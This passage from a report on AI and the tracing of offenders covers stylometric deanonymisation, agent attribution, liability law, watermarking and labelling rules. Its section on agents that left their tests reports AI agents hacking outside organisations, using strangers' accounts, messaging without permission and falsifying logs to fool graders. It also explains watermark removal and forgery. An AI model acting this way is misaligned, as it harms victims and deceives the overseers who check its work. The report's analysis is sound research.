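precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts whose owner is in the database. For those accounts, R is the chance that the system names the right person, and W is the chance that it names the wrong one. F is the chance that it names somebody when the owner isn't in the database.

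Suppose R is 55% and both W and F are 6%. Precision is 90% if every owner is in the database but falls to 48% if only one in ten is, which means more than half of the people the system names are innocent. A database of LinkedIn profiles might contain most of the people on a technology forum but few of those running scams from a compound in Myanmar.

A higher cut-off can reduce false matches. On Reddit data where only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method still found about 9% of the people who could be matched, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. But police would have to know roughly how rare matches were to choose the right cut-off, and in a real investigation they usually wouldn't. A match is therefore a lead rather than proof, and whether it justifies searching someone's home should depend on what else detectives have found.

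### Who is easier to find

The newest models can sometimes recognise an author without searching. In the study that asked models to name an author from a single text, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It had probably learned the reviewers' writing styles and research topics from their other publications.

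The model did much worse with people who had written little. It named the Reddit user behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by those with none. Rewriting also does less to hide well-known authors. Of 34 stories by authors whom Claude Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it identified the writers of 32 before rewriting and about 27 or 28 afterwards.

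So far, AI has probably done more to expose people who write a lot under a lasting pseudonym than to hide them. They can have a chatbot rewrite their next post, but their old posts may already be in a model's training data, and deleting them from the web doesn't remove them from that data. Some of these people are criminals, such as a seller who needs a long-standing forum name to earn customers' trust.

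AI has probably done more to hide people who, like many fraudsters, write short messages from new accounts and reveal nothing about themselves. Rewriting removes the few stylistic clues they would have left, and the text contains little else to match. The benefit is probably small, since police rarely had enough of their writing to identify them by it. It may be larger for an offender who knows his victim, because the victim might recognise his phrasing and have years of his messages to compare.

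The people AI exposes most are therefore often not criminals, and criminals can use AI to find them. Lermen and colleagues warn that scammers could use the same methods to build detailed profiles of their targets, and stalkers could use them to find a victim's pseudonymous account.

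## When an AI agent stands between the offender and the offence

A fraudster who uses an *AI agent* may not have to write to his victims. An agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or an email account, with little human direction. The fraudster who targets pensioners could give it a single instruction and leave it to find them, write to them and tell them where to send their savings.

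People who worry about such agents often merge two claims. The first is that an agent hides who gave the order, which would make a crime harder to attribute to a person. The second is that an agent makes it unclear who is guilty even when the police know whose agent it was, which would make the case harder to prove. Only the first is concealment uplift, because in the second the police have already traced the offender.

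### From the target back to the person

An order passes from a person to an account, then to a model, then to the model's tools, and finally to the target. Investigators usually start at the target and work backwards.

| Link | Records that may exist | If the account is in a false name | If the offender runs the model himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to account | Name, payment details, internet address | Only the details he failed to fake | No account with an AI company |
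| Account to model | Prompts and replies | Still there, but without his real name | Only on his own or a rented machine |
| Model to tools | The agent's commands; logs at the email, hosting or payment services it used | Unchanged | The services still have logs, but no AI company does |
| Tools to target | The victim's logs, the messages, the payments | Unchanged | Unchanged |

An offender who uses a false name or runs the AI model at home still leaves evidence at the target. A false name stops investigators only at the last step, when they try to identify the person. If the offender runs the model at home, investigators can't trace them through an AI company and have to link the tools to the person another way, such as through the payment for a rented server.

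A criminal who runs his own agent leaves no more records outside his own machines than a hacker who works by hand, and he may leave fewer small clues, such as his working hours.

An agent can also keep working long after its user last used it. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the legal researcher Joshua Krook cites Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of forgotten agents to space junk. If an agent commits a fraud in August on an instruction from January, the AI company may no longer have the instruction or the login records that went with it.

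### Tracing agents that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. These were not ordinary crimes. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that in the OpenAI case there was apparently no malicious human behind the agent and nobody directing it step by step. But the incidents show how far a victim can trace an agent, and how much that tracing depends on the company running it.

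OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had set the agents hacking exercises, some of which were impossible, and the agents looked for a way to cheat. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's invitation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and that 700 of them joined the attack.

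Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself and reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. On 16 July its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The company had informed law enforcement, but it didn't know which model the system used, or whether that model was open-weight or belonged to a company it could ask about the attack. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

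OpenAI's technical report explains how the two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's models. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate a test that was still running. They found that agents had been storing files in a stranger's account on another company's service, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among those files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

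Tying the attack to OpenAI therefore took nine days from its start, but only about a day from the alert that prompted OpenAI to investigate. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI without help. OpenAI had earlier warnings too. On 27 June its staff traced suspicious network activity to agents doing the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down the service the agents had compromised, but it resumed its hacking tests two days later.

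Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. By the next day, staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. The models had wrongly been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

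Rigsby's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports a fourth case, which happened in January in test sessions that the review had missed. Anthropic found it months later.

In the July investigations, attribution was quick once the company searched its own logs. Most of the delay came earlier, when victims hadn't noticed the attack or the company didn't know to look. This is encouraging for police who can persuade an AI company to search its records, but much less so for a victim working alone, since Hugging Face could describe the attack in detail and still not say whose agents had carried it out.

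A criminal would not have contacted Hugging Face to share information. He could have deleted his logs, and the trail might have ended at a rented server and a stranger's storage account. Legitimate companies do not always come forward at once either. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a programming wiki in May and June, and that the edits went undetected until late August. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that OpenAI acknowledged the activity after weeks of silence.

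OpenAI says that in the Hugging Face attack its agents used four accounts belonging to other people, one of them to relay traffic. Nobody had asked the agents to hide where the attack came from. The agents apparently used the accounts to reach the internet and store files, but this also put strangers' accounts between the victim and OpenAI. An agent could hide a criminal in the same way without being asked to.

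Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had disguised some of their commands, which made about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated false in places. The falsifications were all small and were meant to fool the software that marked the agents' tests. Still, a defence lawyer could fairly ask how a court can rely on a log that the agent was able to alter.

### Identifiers and signed orders

One way to help victims tell whose agent attacked them is to make agents carry identification. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a website should be able to check whether it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent is acting for, and whether that person has authorised what it is trying to do. The user creates a digital authorisation for a particular agent, the agent presents it, and the website verifies it before letting the agent in.

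*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes one way to build this. The owner signs a credential that names the agent, lists what it may do and expires at a set time. If the agent misbehaves, the owner can cancel the credential sooner. Payment companies are developing similar systems for shopping. *Provable Authority* (2026) mentions a Google protocol that ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction, and a Visa one that lets shops check which agent they are dealing with.

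Several organisations would have to share the work. Under *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers would build the systems that issue credentials, and the organisations that deploy agents would keep the credentials up to date. Cloud companies would tie each credential to the place where the agent runs, so that a thief couldn't use it elsewhere. This matters because credentials are often stolen. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.

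A signature proves only that somebody with the right digital key approved the order. Someone still has to check who owns the key, and a criminal with a convincing synthetic identity might pass that check the way he would pass a bank's. The record can also point to the wrong person. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that common login standards don't stop an attacker from tricking a properly identified agent into misusing its access. Police who traced the credential would then find the agent's innocent owner instead of the attacker.

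Long chains of agents also weaken verification. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, cites a formal result that one unverifiable agent undermines verification for every agent after it. If the fraudster's anonymous agent hires a reputable company's agent to send emails, nobody can verify who wanted them sent, even though the sender is verified.

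The more basic problem is that criminals have no reason to give their agents identifiers voluntarily. A burglar keeps a number plate on his car, even though witnesses can read it, because the police stop cars without one. To enforce identifiers for agents, banks and websites would similarly have to turn away agents without them. Even then, an agent that can use a browser might pose as a human visitor.

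Voluntary identifiers could still help with detection. Imagine that 10,000 agents visit a bank's website each day and ten of them work for criminals. If 95% of the honest agents carry credentials and the criminals' agents don't, about 510 agents lack them, and the criminals' share of that group is about 2% instead of 0.1%. The bank has far fewer visits to examine, but it still doesn't know who sent the ten.

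### People who don't know the plan

Krook is mainly concerned with what happens to guilt when an AI agent hires people. Online job platforms let customers hire strangers for small tasks, and one new site lets AI agents post the jobs. On that site, one agent offered to pay someone to meet its user at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi.

An AI agent planning a bank robbery could use such a site to hire one person to rent a van and another to drive it. Each job looks harmless on its own. If the driver knows nothing about the robbery, English law treats him as an *innocent agent*, a person whom somebody else uses to commit a crime. He isn't guilty, and the law treats the person who used him as having committed the crime.

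The classic example is the sixteenth-century case of *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who ate it and died. Saunders was guilty of murder, although he hadn't handed the child the apple himself. His wife wasn't guilty, because she didn't know it was poisoned.

This rule shifts the blame to whoever made the plan. If that was an AI agent, the blame has to shift again, to a human, because the agent has no legal personality and can't form a criminal intention. Krook agrees that a user who told the agent to rob the bank is plainly liable.

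Blame is hard to assign when no human wanted the crime. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and later discovers that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend this, the developer didn't foresee it, and the people the agent hired may have thought they were working for a real company. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of situation a *responsibility gap*. He argued that when a machine learns to behave in ways its maker can't predict, nobody has enough control over it to be fairly blamed.

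Krook considers five scenarios: an agent that goes beyond its orders, a criminal user, an unknown user, a group of users, and a network of agents that give each other orders. Each involves four parties (the user, the agent, the developer and the person hired), which makes 20 outcomes. Krook finds the party clearly liable in one, not liable in nine, and possibly liable in ten, depending on what the party knew, intended or neglected.

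The nine outcomes in which a party escapes liability make the gap look wider than it is. Five of them concern the AI agent, which appears in every scenario and cannot be guilty under present law. The agent is a tool, like a burglar's crowbar, and shouldn't be counted as a party that escaped justice. Without it, a party escapes liability in four of 15 outcomes. One of those four is the unknown user, who escapes because the police can't find him, and changing the definition of guilt wouldn't help them find him.

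### How much existing law already covers

Most people who use an AI agent to commit a crime are in much the same legal position as if they had used a person. Someone who orders a fraud is guilty of it. Someone who helps with a crime is guilty if he knew the essential facts, and a hired driver who suspected a robbery but deliberately didn't ask may be guilty too. Where recklessness is enough for an offence, a user who runs an agent knowing that it tends to break the law could also be convicted.

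A harder case is when a user tells an AI agent to commit one crime and it commits another. Krook relies on a 1985 ruling under which an accomplice could be guilty of a further crime if he had foreseen it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that approach in *R v Jogee* in 2016 and held that foresight is only evidence of intent. This user is therefore somewhat harder to convict under English law than Krook suggests.

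American lawyers have reached similar conclusions about hacking. An article in Lawfare argues that manipulating an AI system into producing and running harmful code can already be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. In August 2026 an appeals court considered whether an AI shopping assistant had accessed Amazon's website without permission. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the court held that, on the facts of the case, the user, not the AI tool, accessed the site. That reasoning would make it hard for a hacker to blame his agent. However, the law firm thinks the outcome may depend on whether the user's own device or the AI company's system contacts the website, so the reasoning may not apply to an agent that runs entirely on a company's servers.

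The law is least clear about companies whose agents do harm that nobody ordered. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic could be liable under the US hacking law for what their test agents did. That law requires intent, and law firms quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say no court has yet decided how to find intent when an AI program breaks in by itself. In Britain, Mishcon de Reya says the 1990 hacking law may not cover someone who negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system. These questions concern careless companies more than fraudsters.

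Krook would fill the gaps by spreading liability among the people around the agent. Users and hired workers would be *strictly liable*, meaning guilty without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge, which Krook compares to the rules for keepers of dangerous animals. It would become an offence to deliberately get round a model's safety rules to do harm, although Krook accepts that such a law could burden people who test models for research. Developers would be strictly liable for risks to society as a whole. Courts could judge a company's state of mind from its systems and policies instead of looking for one guilty manager.

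Krook rejects punishing the AI itself, because its user could open a new account and carry on. The same objection applies to banning an agent's identifier.

Strict liability would help prosecutors who have a suspect but can't prove what he meant his agent to do. It wouldn't directly help identify an unknown user. Developers who feared liability might check their customers more carefully, which could make users easier to identify, but that would give offenders another reason to run an open model at home.

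### Cheating at a distance

An agent may also encourage people to offend even when it doesn't make them harder to catch. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 8,000 participants, on how people behave when a machine can cheat for them. In some, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. In others, they played a game where they could evade tax by misreporting their earnings.

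Some participants reported the numbers themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine by giving it explicit rules, choosing the examples it learned from, or setting a broad goal for how much to favour profit over honesty.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, according to Scientific American. Neuroscience News' *When Machines Become Our Moral Loophole* reports that only 12–16% stayed honest when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting it a broad goal. People who chose a goal never had to tell the machine to lie, even if they could guess that it would.

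The experiments changed how people gave the order, not how likely they were to be caught. Becker's model can accommodate the result if we add the discomfort of doing wrong, m, which a person feels whether or not anyone finds out. The net gain from an offence is then

Y − pf − m

Suppose a man could make $500 from a false insurance claim, with an expected punishment (pf) of $100. If lying to the insurer would trouble him as much as losing $600, he would be $200 worse off, so he doesn't do it. If an agent fills in the form and his discomfort falls to the equivalent of $200, he gains $200 overall, though his chance of being traced hasn't changed. Anyone who saw only that false claims had risen since agents became common might wrongly conclude that AI was making culprits harder to trace.

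The percentages can't be applied directly to real crime, because the participants played a dice game for small sums, whereas fraud can cost a pensioner his savings. Professional fraudsters may already feel little discomfort about cheating, so the effect is probably strongest among people who have never offended.

Human helpers can provide the same distance. Köbis and colleagues found that people didn't always ask machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents. The bigger difference was that machines were far more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit bans on cheating in the particular task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Gang leaders have always been able to delegate crimes, but they had to find people willing to commit them. An AI agent lets someone without accomplices delegate too.

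Vague orders could also make a case harder to prove. An offender who asks his agent only to make him money leaves no written request for a fraud, and he can claim to be as surprised as the user in Krook's pyramid scheme example. But the agent has to send the money somewhere, and if the offender receives it and keeps it after the victims complain, a jury may not believe him.

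## What watermarks, content credentials and detectors can attribute

When a fraudster's AI agent writes to a pensioner, the message could carry a sign that a machine wrote it. An AI company can add a *watermark*, a hidden statistical signal that software can recognise. It can also attach *content credentials*, signed information about which tools made and edited a file. If a message has neither, investigators can try a *detector*, software that looks for the traces AI tends to leave in text, pictures or sound.

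The EU, California and China now require AI companies to mark some of what their systems produce. These marks can help investigators trace a crime, but they mostly identify the AI tool used, not the person who used it.

| Method | Model or device | Account | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark that all users share | The company's model, or just the fact that AI was used | No | No |
| Watermark with a code for each user | The company's model | Yes, if the company keeps a list of the codes | Only if the account is in a real name |
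| Content credentials from an AI service | The company, the system and the time | Only if the company can look up the file in its own records | Only if the creator chose to add a name |
| Content credentials from a camera | The make, the model and the time | No | Only if the photographer chose to add a name |
| Detector | Probably AI, and occasionally which model | No | No |

### How a text watermark works

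A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then picks one. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a signal in those picks:

1. Software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
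2. The generator divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a different division after each token.
3. The software makes the green tokens somewhat more probable.
4. The model picks its next token as usual.

A reader won't notice, because there are often several equally good ways to continue a sentence. But anyone with the key can recreate the green lists and count how many green tokens a text contains, without needing the model. A person who doesn't know the key will use about as many as chance predicts, while the watermarked model uses more. The test measures the excess:

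z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance predicts, and the bottom is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number usually varies.

Suppose the letter to the pensioner has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green each time. Chance predicts 100 green tokens, give or take about seven. If the letter has 130, then

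z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Text without the watermark would score this high about once in 90,000 times, so police would have good reason to suspect the model.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried the test on about 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens each. They flagged a text as watermarked if z was above 4, a threshold that should wrongly flag about three in 100,000 unwatermarked texts. The test detected 98.4% of the watermarked ones. A flag would therefore be about 33,000 times as likely if the watermarked model wrote the text as if it didn't. This likelihood ratio is very high, but it is the same for every user of the model, so it doesn't help identify which of them generated the text.

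### How far to trust the test

The figure of one in 90,000 assumes that the number of green tokens follows a bell curve. An exact calculation that treats each token as a fair coin toss gives about one in 75,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test raised more false alarms than the theory predicted. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) checked the error rates on 100,000 Wikipedia passages and recommends more exact tests and a different way of scoring tokens. By contrast, *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) proves that the test keeps false alarms to the intended rate, but the proof treats the green lists as random, and the bell curve is more accurate for long texts than for short ones.

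Repetition can also cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name 30 times gets 30 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. Unless the detector corrects for repetition, a court should be wary of a match on a letter that keeps repeating a bank's name.

The watermark is weakest when the model has little choice about what to write, such as when it recites memorised text. Code often leaves little choice too, because the start of a line may largely determine the rest. A watermark is therefore likely to be easier to find in a long romance-scam message than in a short piece of malware.

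### Finding one user among a billion

A key that all customers share can identify only the model. To identify a customer, a company could give each one a separate key and test a suspicious text against every key. If the company had a billion users, the letter with 130 green tokens would match the keys of about 11,000 innocent people by chance. Searching all their accounts would raise the same objections as a warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot for a similar letter.

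A longer letter or a stronger signal would help. With 500 tokens and the same share of them green, z would be about 6.7, and only about one in 100 searches of a billion keys would produce a false match. The 200-token texts in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test had a stronger signal, averaging 159.5 green tokens for a z of 8.4. At that level, a false match would be very unlikely even among a billion users. Tracing text to an account is therefore mathematically possible, but it becomes unreliable when the text is short, predictable or edited, and fraudsters' letters are often all three.

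A company could instead use one key and hide a code number for the user in the watermark. A service with 800 million users would need 30 binary digits to give each one a different code. If software misread each digit 1% of the time, it would get the whole code right only 74% of the time. Three-quarters of the possible codes would be in use, so most misread codes would belong to another user. Extra digits can correct such errors, but they need more text to carry them.

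Either method would also need a list that links each key or code to an account. The account may still not identify the user if they stole it or opened it with a synthetic identity. The main advantage over searching the company's stored conversations is that the code could identify the account even after the company had deleted those conversations.

The loss of privacy would mostly affect honest users. Everything they wrote with the service's help would carry a permanent code, including an anonymous complaint about an employer or a post about leaving a violent partner. Anyone who could read the codes could link a person's posts to one another without knowing the person's name, and if the list matching codes to users leaked, they could learn the name too. A company could reduce this risk by keeping the tool that reads the codes to itself and using it only under a warrant, but its users would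 have to trust it to keep to that.

### Pictures and sound

Google uses SynthID to watermark text, images, audio and video from its AI tools. The text version uses a secret key to influence the choice between likely words, but its method differs from that of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. In pictures and sound, the watermark is a set of small changes that people can't easily see or hear. A match shows that a Google tool probably made or altered the content, but not who asked for it.

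*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes using watermarks to show that AI made a piece of content or to identify the specific model. A code identifying the user is easier to fit in a picture than in a short letter, because even a small picture contains hundreds of thousands of pixels, which leave room for more information.

*TRACEMARK* (2026) uses such codes to identify people who ask an AI service to edit a picture. The system adds a user's code to the original picture before the AI changes it, then tries to recover the code from the result. It can distinguish 500 users, and nine binary digits would be enough for that. The study also examines when edits cause so many errors in the recovered code that the user's identity becomes ambiguous.

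A code in the image that identifies the user's account could help most in image-based abuse, where a fake picture may show nothing about who made it. But the service would have to cooperate, and services that sell this kind of picture have little reason to help police find their customers. In any case, Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) notes that the EU is banning "nudifier" apps from December 2026.

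### What content credentials prove

Content credentials are a signed record of how a file was made. When a program or camera creates a file, it lists facts such as its own name, the time and any edits. It also calculates a short digital fingerprint of the content, then signs the list and fingerprint with a private key. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since.

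The main standard for content credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The signature in a credential usually belongs to the software company or camera maker, so it identifies a tool or a type of device. A photographer or news agency can add a name. A fraudster has no reason to add one, and any name he does add may be false.

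A valid signature also doesn't show that the content is truthful. For example, a photograph of a forged passport can carry a valid signature from the camera that took it.

Credentials are easy to lose because most of them are metadata, which travels with the file but isn't part of the picture. Websites may remove metadata from uploads, often to save space or protect privacy. The viewer then no longer has the signature, the time or the name of the tool. Missing credentials don't make a picture suspicious, since most genuine photographs have never had any. A watermark is part of the picture and can survive the loss of metadata, which is why some companies use both.

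### Detectors that work without a mark

People are bad at telling whether a picture is AI-generated. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* cites a 2022 study by Nightingale and Farid in which participants classified real and AI-generated faces correctly 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Software can do better by learning statistical patterns from many examples, but developers have to update it as generative models change.

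Detectors attribute even less than watermarks do. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) reviews the field and finds that detectors generally can't trace content to the model that made it. Other methods, called *fingerprinting*, are meant to match content to a particular model or customer, but they often require access to the model's internal workings or training data, which police won't have when they're investigating an unknown model.

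A detector's usefulness depends on what happens after it flags something. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people who apply to a bank online use an AI-generated face. A detector flags 90 of them, along with 495 (5%) of the honest applicants. The bank can ask all 585 to visit a branch, and may consider this worthwhile to stop 90 false accounts. The same list would be much less useful to a detective, because 85% of the people on it are innocent and the other 90 have given the bank a face that isn't theirs.

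### Removal and forgery

An offender who knows about a watermark can try to remove it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that the strictest version of their watermark would survive quite heavy editing. Even if an attacker who knew the scheme changed 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way possible, the detection score, z, would still be about 6.3. But *Who Owns the Output* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that no language-model watermark can withstand every attack, even if the attacker knows neither the key nor the scheme.

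A watermark removal rate from one experiment is hard to apply to crime, because it depends on how long the content is, how much quality the attacker will sacrifice and whether he tries at all. Many fraudsters may never think about watermarks, but those most careful to avoid being traced are the most likely to remove the mark or use a model that never adds one. A company usually adds a text watermark through the software that runs its model, so someone who runs an open-weight model himself can leave it out.

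A missing watermark is weak evidence that a person made something, but a watermark is much stronger evidence that AI did, unless somebody has forged it.

*MetaSeal* (2025) addresses forgery. Some image watermarks add the same pattern to every picture a company makes, so someone can copy the pattern onto a picture the company didn't make. The company may then be blamed for harmful content. *MetaSeal* proposes a cryptographically protected mark that depends on the picture's content, so that a mark copied from one picture won't be valid on another.

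Forgery would do more harm if watermarks carried user codes. A forged mark would then lead police to an innocent customer and could give them a reason to search his home. Police would need separate evidence before relying on such a match.

### What the law requires

The three sets of rules have different scopes, but each concentrates on showing that content came from AI.

| | EU | California | China |
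|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, with major changes on 30 September 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Text, images, audio and video |
| What the hidden mark must show | That AI made or altered the content | The company, the system and version, the time, and a unique identifier | The type of content, the company's name or code, and a content number |
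| Must the mark identify the user? | No | No | No |

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to put a software-readable mark on what their AI systems generate, and to provide a way to check for the mark. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). The rule was due to apply to everyone from 2 August 2026, but a late amendment gave existing systems four more months.

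According to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), the marking rule is meant to help people distinguish AI content from other content and check its origin. Companies don't have to keep a full history of each item. The rule doesn't cover source code, so it doesn't apply to malware. It covers an email that an agent writes for a person to read, but not the agent's actions on a website. It also doesn't cover small corrections to grammar and readability, so if the pensioner fraudster drafts the letter himself and has a chatbot fix his English, the letter may not need a mark.

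A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the EU AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the code generally requires two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Ordinary text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). This threshold excludes most text messages and many short emails.

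The first draft of the EU's AI transparency code came closer to attribution. It would have required companies to keep fingerprints or logs of their systems' output where necessary, but the final code makes this optional. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026), from a standards body for the news media, quotes a passage that encourages companies to add more detailed metadata, but "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". IPTC believes that C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed metadata. It also says that no existing technology meets all four of the law's standards for marking, which must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

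The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November 2026, up from about 190 at the end of July. The 103 that had signed the section on marking include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The largest Western companies have therefore accepted the rules, but these figures don't show what share of AI content carries a mark that anyone can still read.

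California's AI Transparency Act was due to start on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it to 2 August, and another law, SB 1000, changed it again less than two months later. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the Act now covers any generative AI system open to the public in California. It previously covered only those with more than a million monthly users. The Act requires a mark on a fake video of a celebrity but not on a fraudster's letters, because it doesn't cover text.

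The unique identifier is the part of California's mark that could help police most. A detective could read it from a video and ask the company which account created the video, if the company has kept a record linking the two. But Morrison Foerster doesn't mention any duty to keep such a record. The law also generally bars the free tool that lets people check for marks from revealing personal information it finds in the content, unless the person concerned agrees. Nor can companies demand more personal information from users than they strictly need to comply with the law.

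From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must look for standard provenance data and show it to users, and must not knowingly strip it out if they can avoid it. Sites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly offer ones that fail to add the required marks. This may make unmarked open models harder to find, but it won't affect copies that people have already downloaded. From 2028, new cameras and phones sold in the state must be able to record the manufacturer, the device's name and version number, and the time, none of which identifies the owner.

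China comes closest to linking content to a user. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* lists what the hidden label in a file's metadata must contain, and says the rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. Most content also needs a visible label. Users can ask for a version without one, but the company must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025). Separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require companies to verify their users' identities. Together, the labels, logs and identity checks could let police trace a content number to a company and then to a person, although the label itself doesn't name anyone.

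The label is less helpful for following content as it spreads. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that, to keep costs down, the label records only the most recent platform to distribute an item. If a fake video moves through three platforms, police can identify the third from the label but not where the video first appeared.

### Knowing which company to ask

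Even a mark that identifies only the model can help investigators find an account, because they then know which company to ask for records. A watermark would not have helped Hugging Face identify whose agents had attacked it, since an agent's commands don't normally carry one. But it could help when a victim still has a letter or a video.

In the earlier invented example, police used provider records to identify 4.2% of fraudsters who used AI. If watermarks raised the share of cases in which police knew what to ask for from 20% to 50%, and nothing else changed, they would identify 10.5%. The gain would be smaller if fraudsters responded by switching to open models or removing the marks.

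Investigators may currently have to try each company's detector in turn. The EU code requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service or a readable signpost in the content. It also guarantees law enforcement free access without limits on volume. Companies may include a forensic method of detection, but they don't have to (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Once police have the company's name, they would still need a court order or something similar to get the customer's name.

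No watermark or content credential is known to have helped identify an offender in the fraud and cybercrime cases described in earlier sections. Most of those cases began before the marking laws took effect, so they are a poor guide to what marks might do in 2027.

China's rules are older, and its authorities have punished many more people for misusing AI. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts by early September. Some of the accounts had used AI to copy the faces and voices of public figures. The article doesn't report whether hidden labels led to any of the removals or account penalties. Platforms had also improved their software for recognising manipulated faces and cloned voices. A platform can close an account without knowing who owns it,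 so the figures don't show how many people the authorities identified.

### What labels do for victims

Supporters of these laws can reply that their main purpose was never to trace criminals. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, calling the Act a victory for "digital safety and consumer trust". The Commission's guidelines similarly list the public first among those who benefit from marking, followed by regulators, researchers, the media and online platforms.

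A label can prevent a fraud even if nobody finds the fraudster. Suppose a fake video of a celebrity would persuade 20 people to invest $5,000 each. If a warning on the video puts off half of them, those ten people keep $50,000. In Becker's terms, the label reduces the fraudster's takings (Y) and leaves the chance of punishment (p) unchanged. Labels could therefore protect people from offenders abroad, whom the police can rarely reach.

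The reply is persuasive for content that spreads through large platforms, which can check for marks and warn viewers. It is weaker for a letter or a phone call, because the pensioner would have to suspect something before checking it. Labels could also help some fraudsters, because people who are used to seeing warnings on AI videos may be more likely to trust a fake without one.

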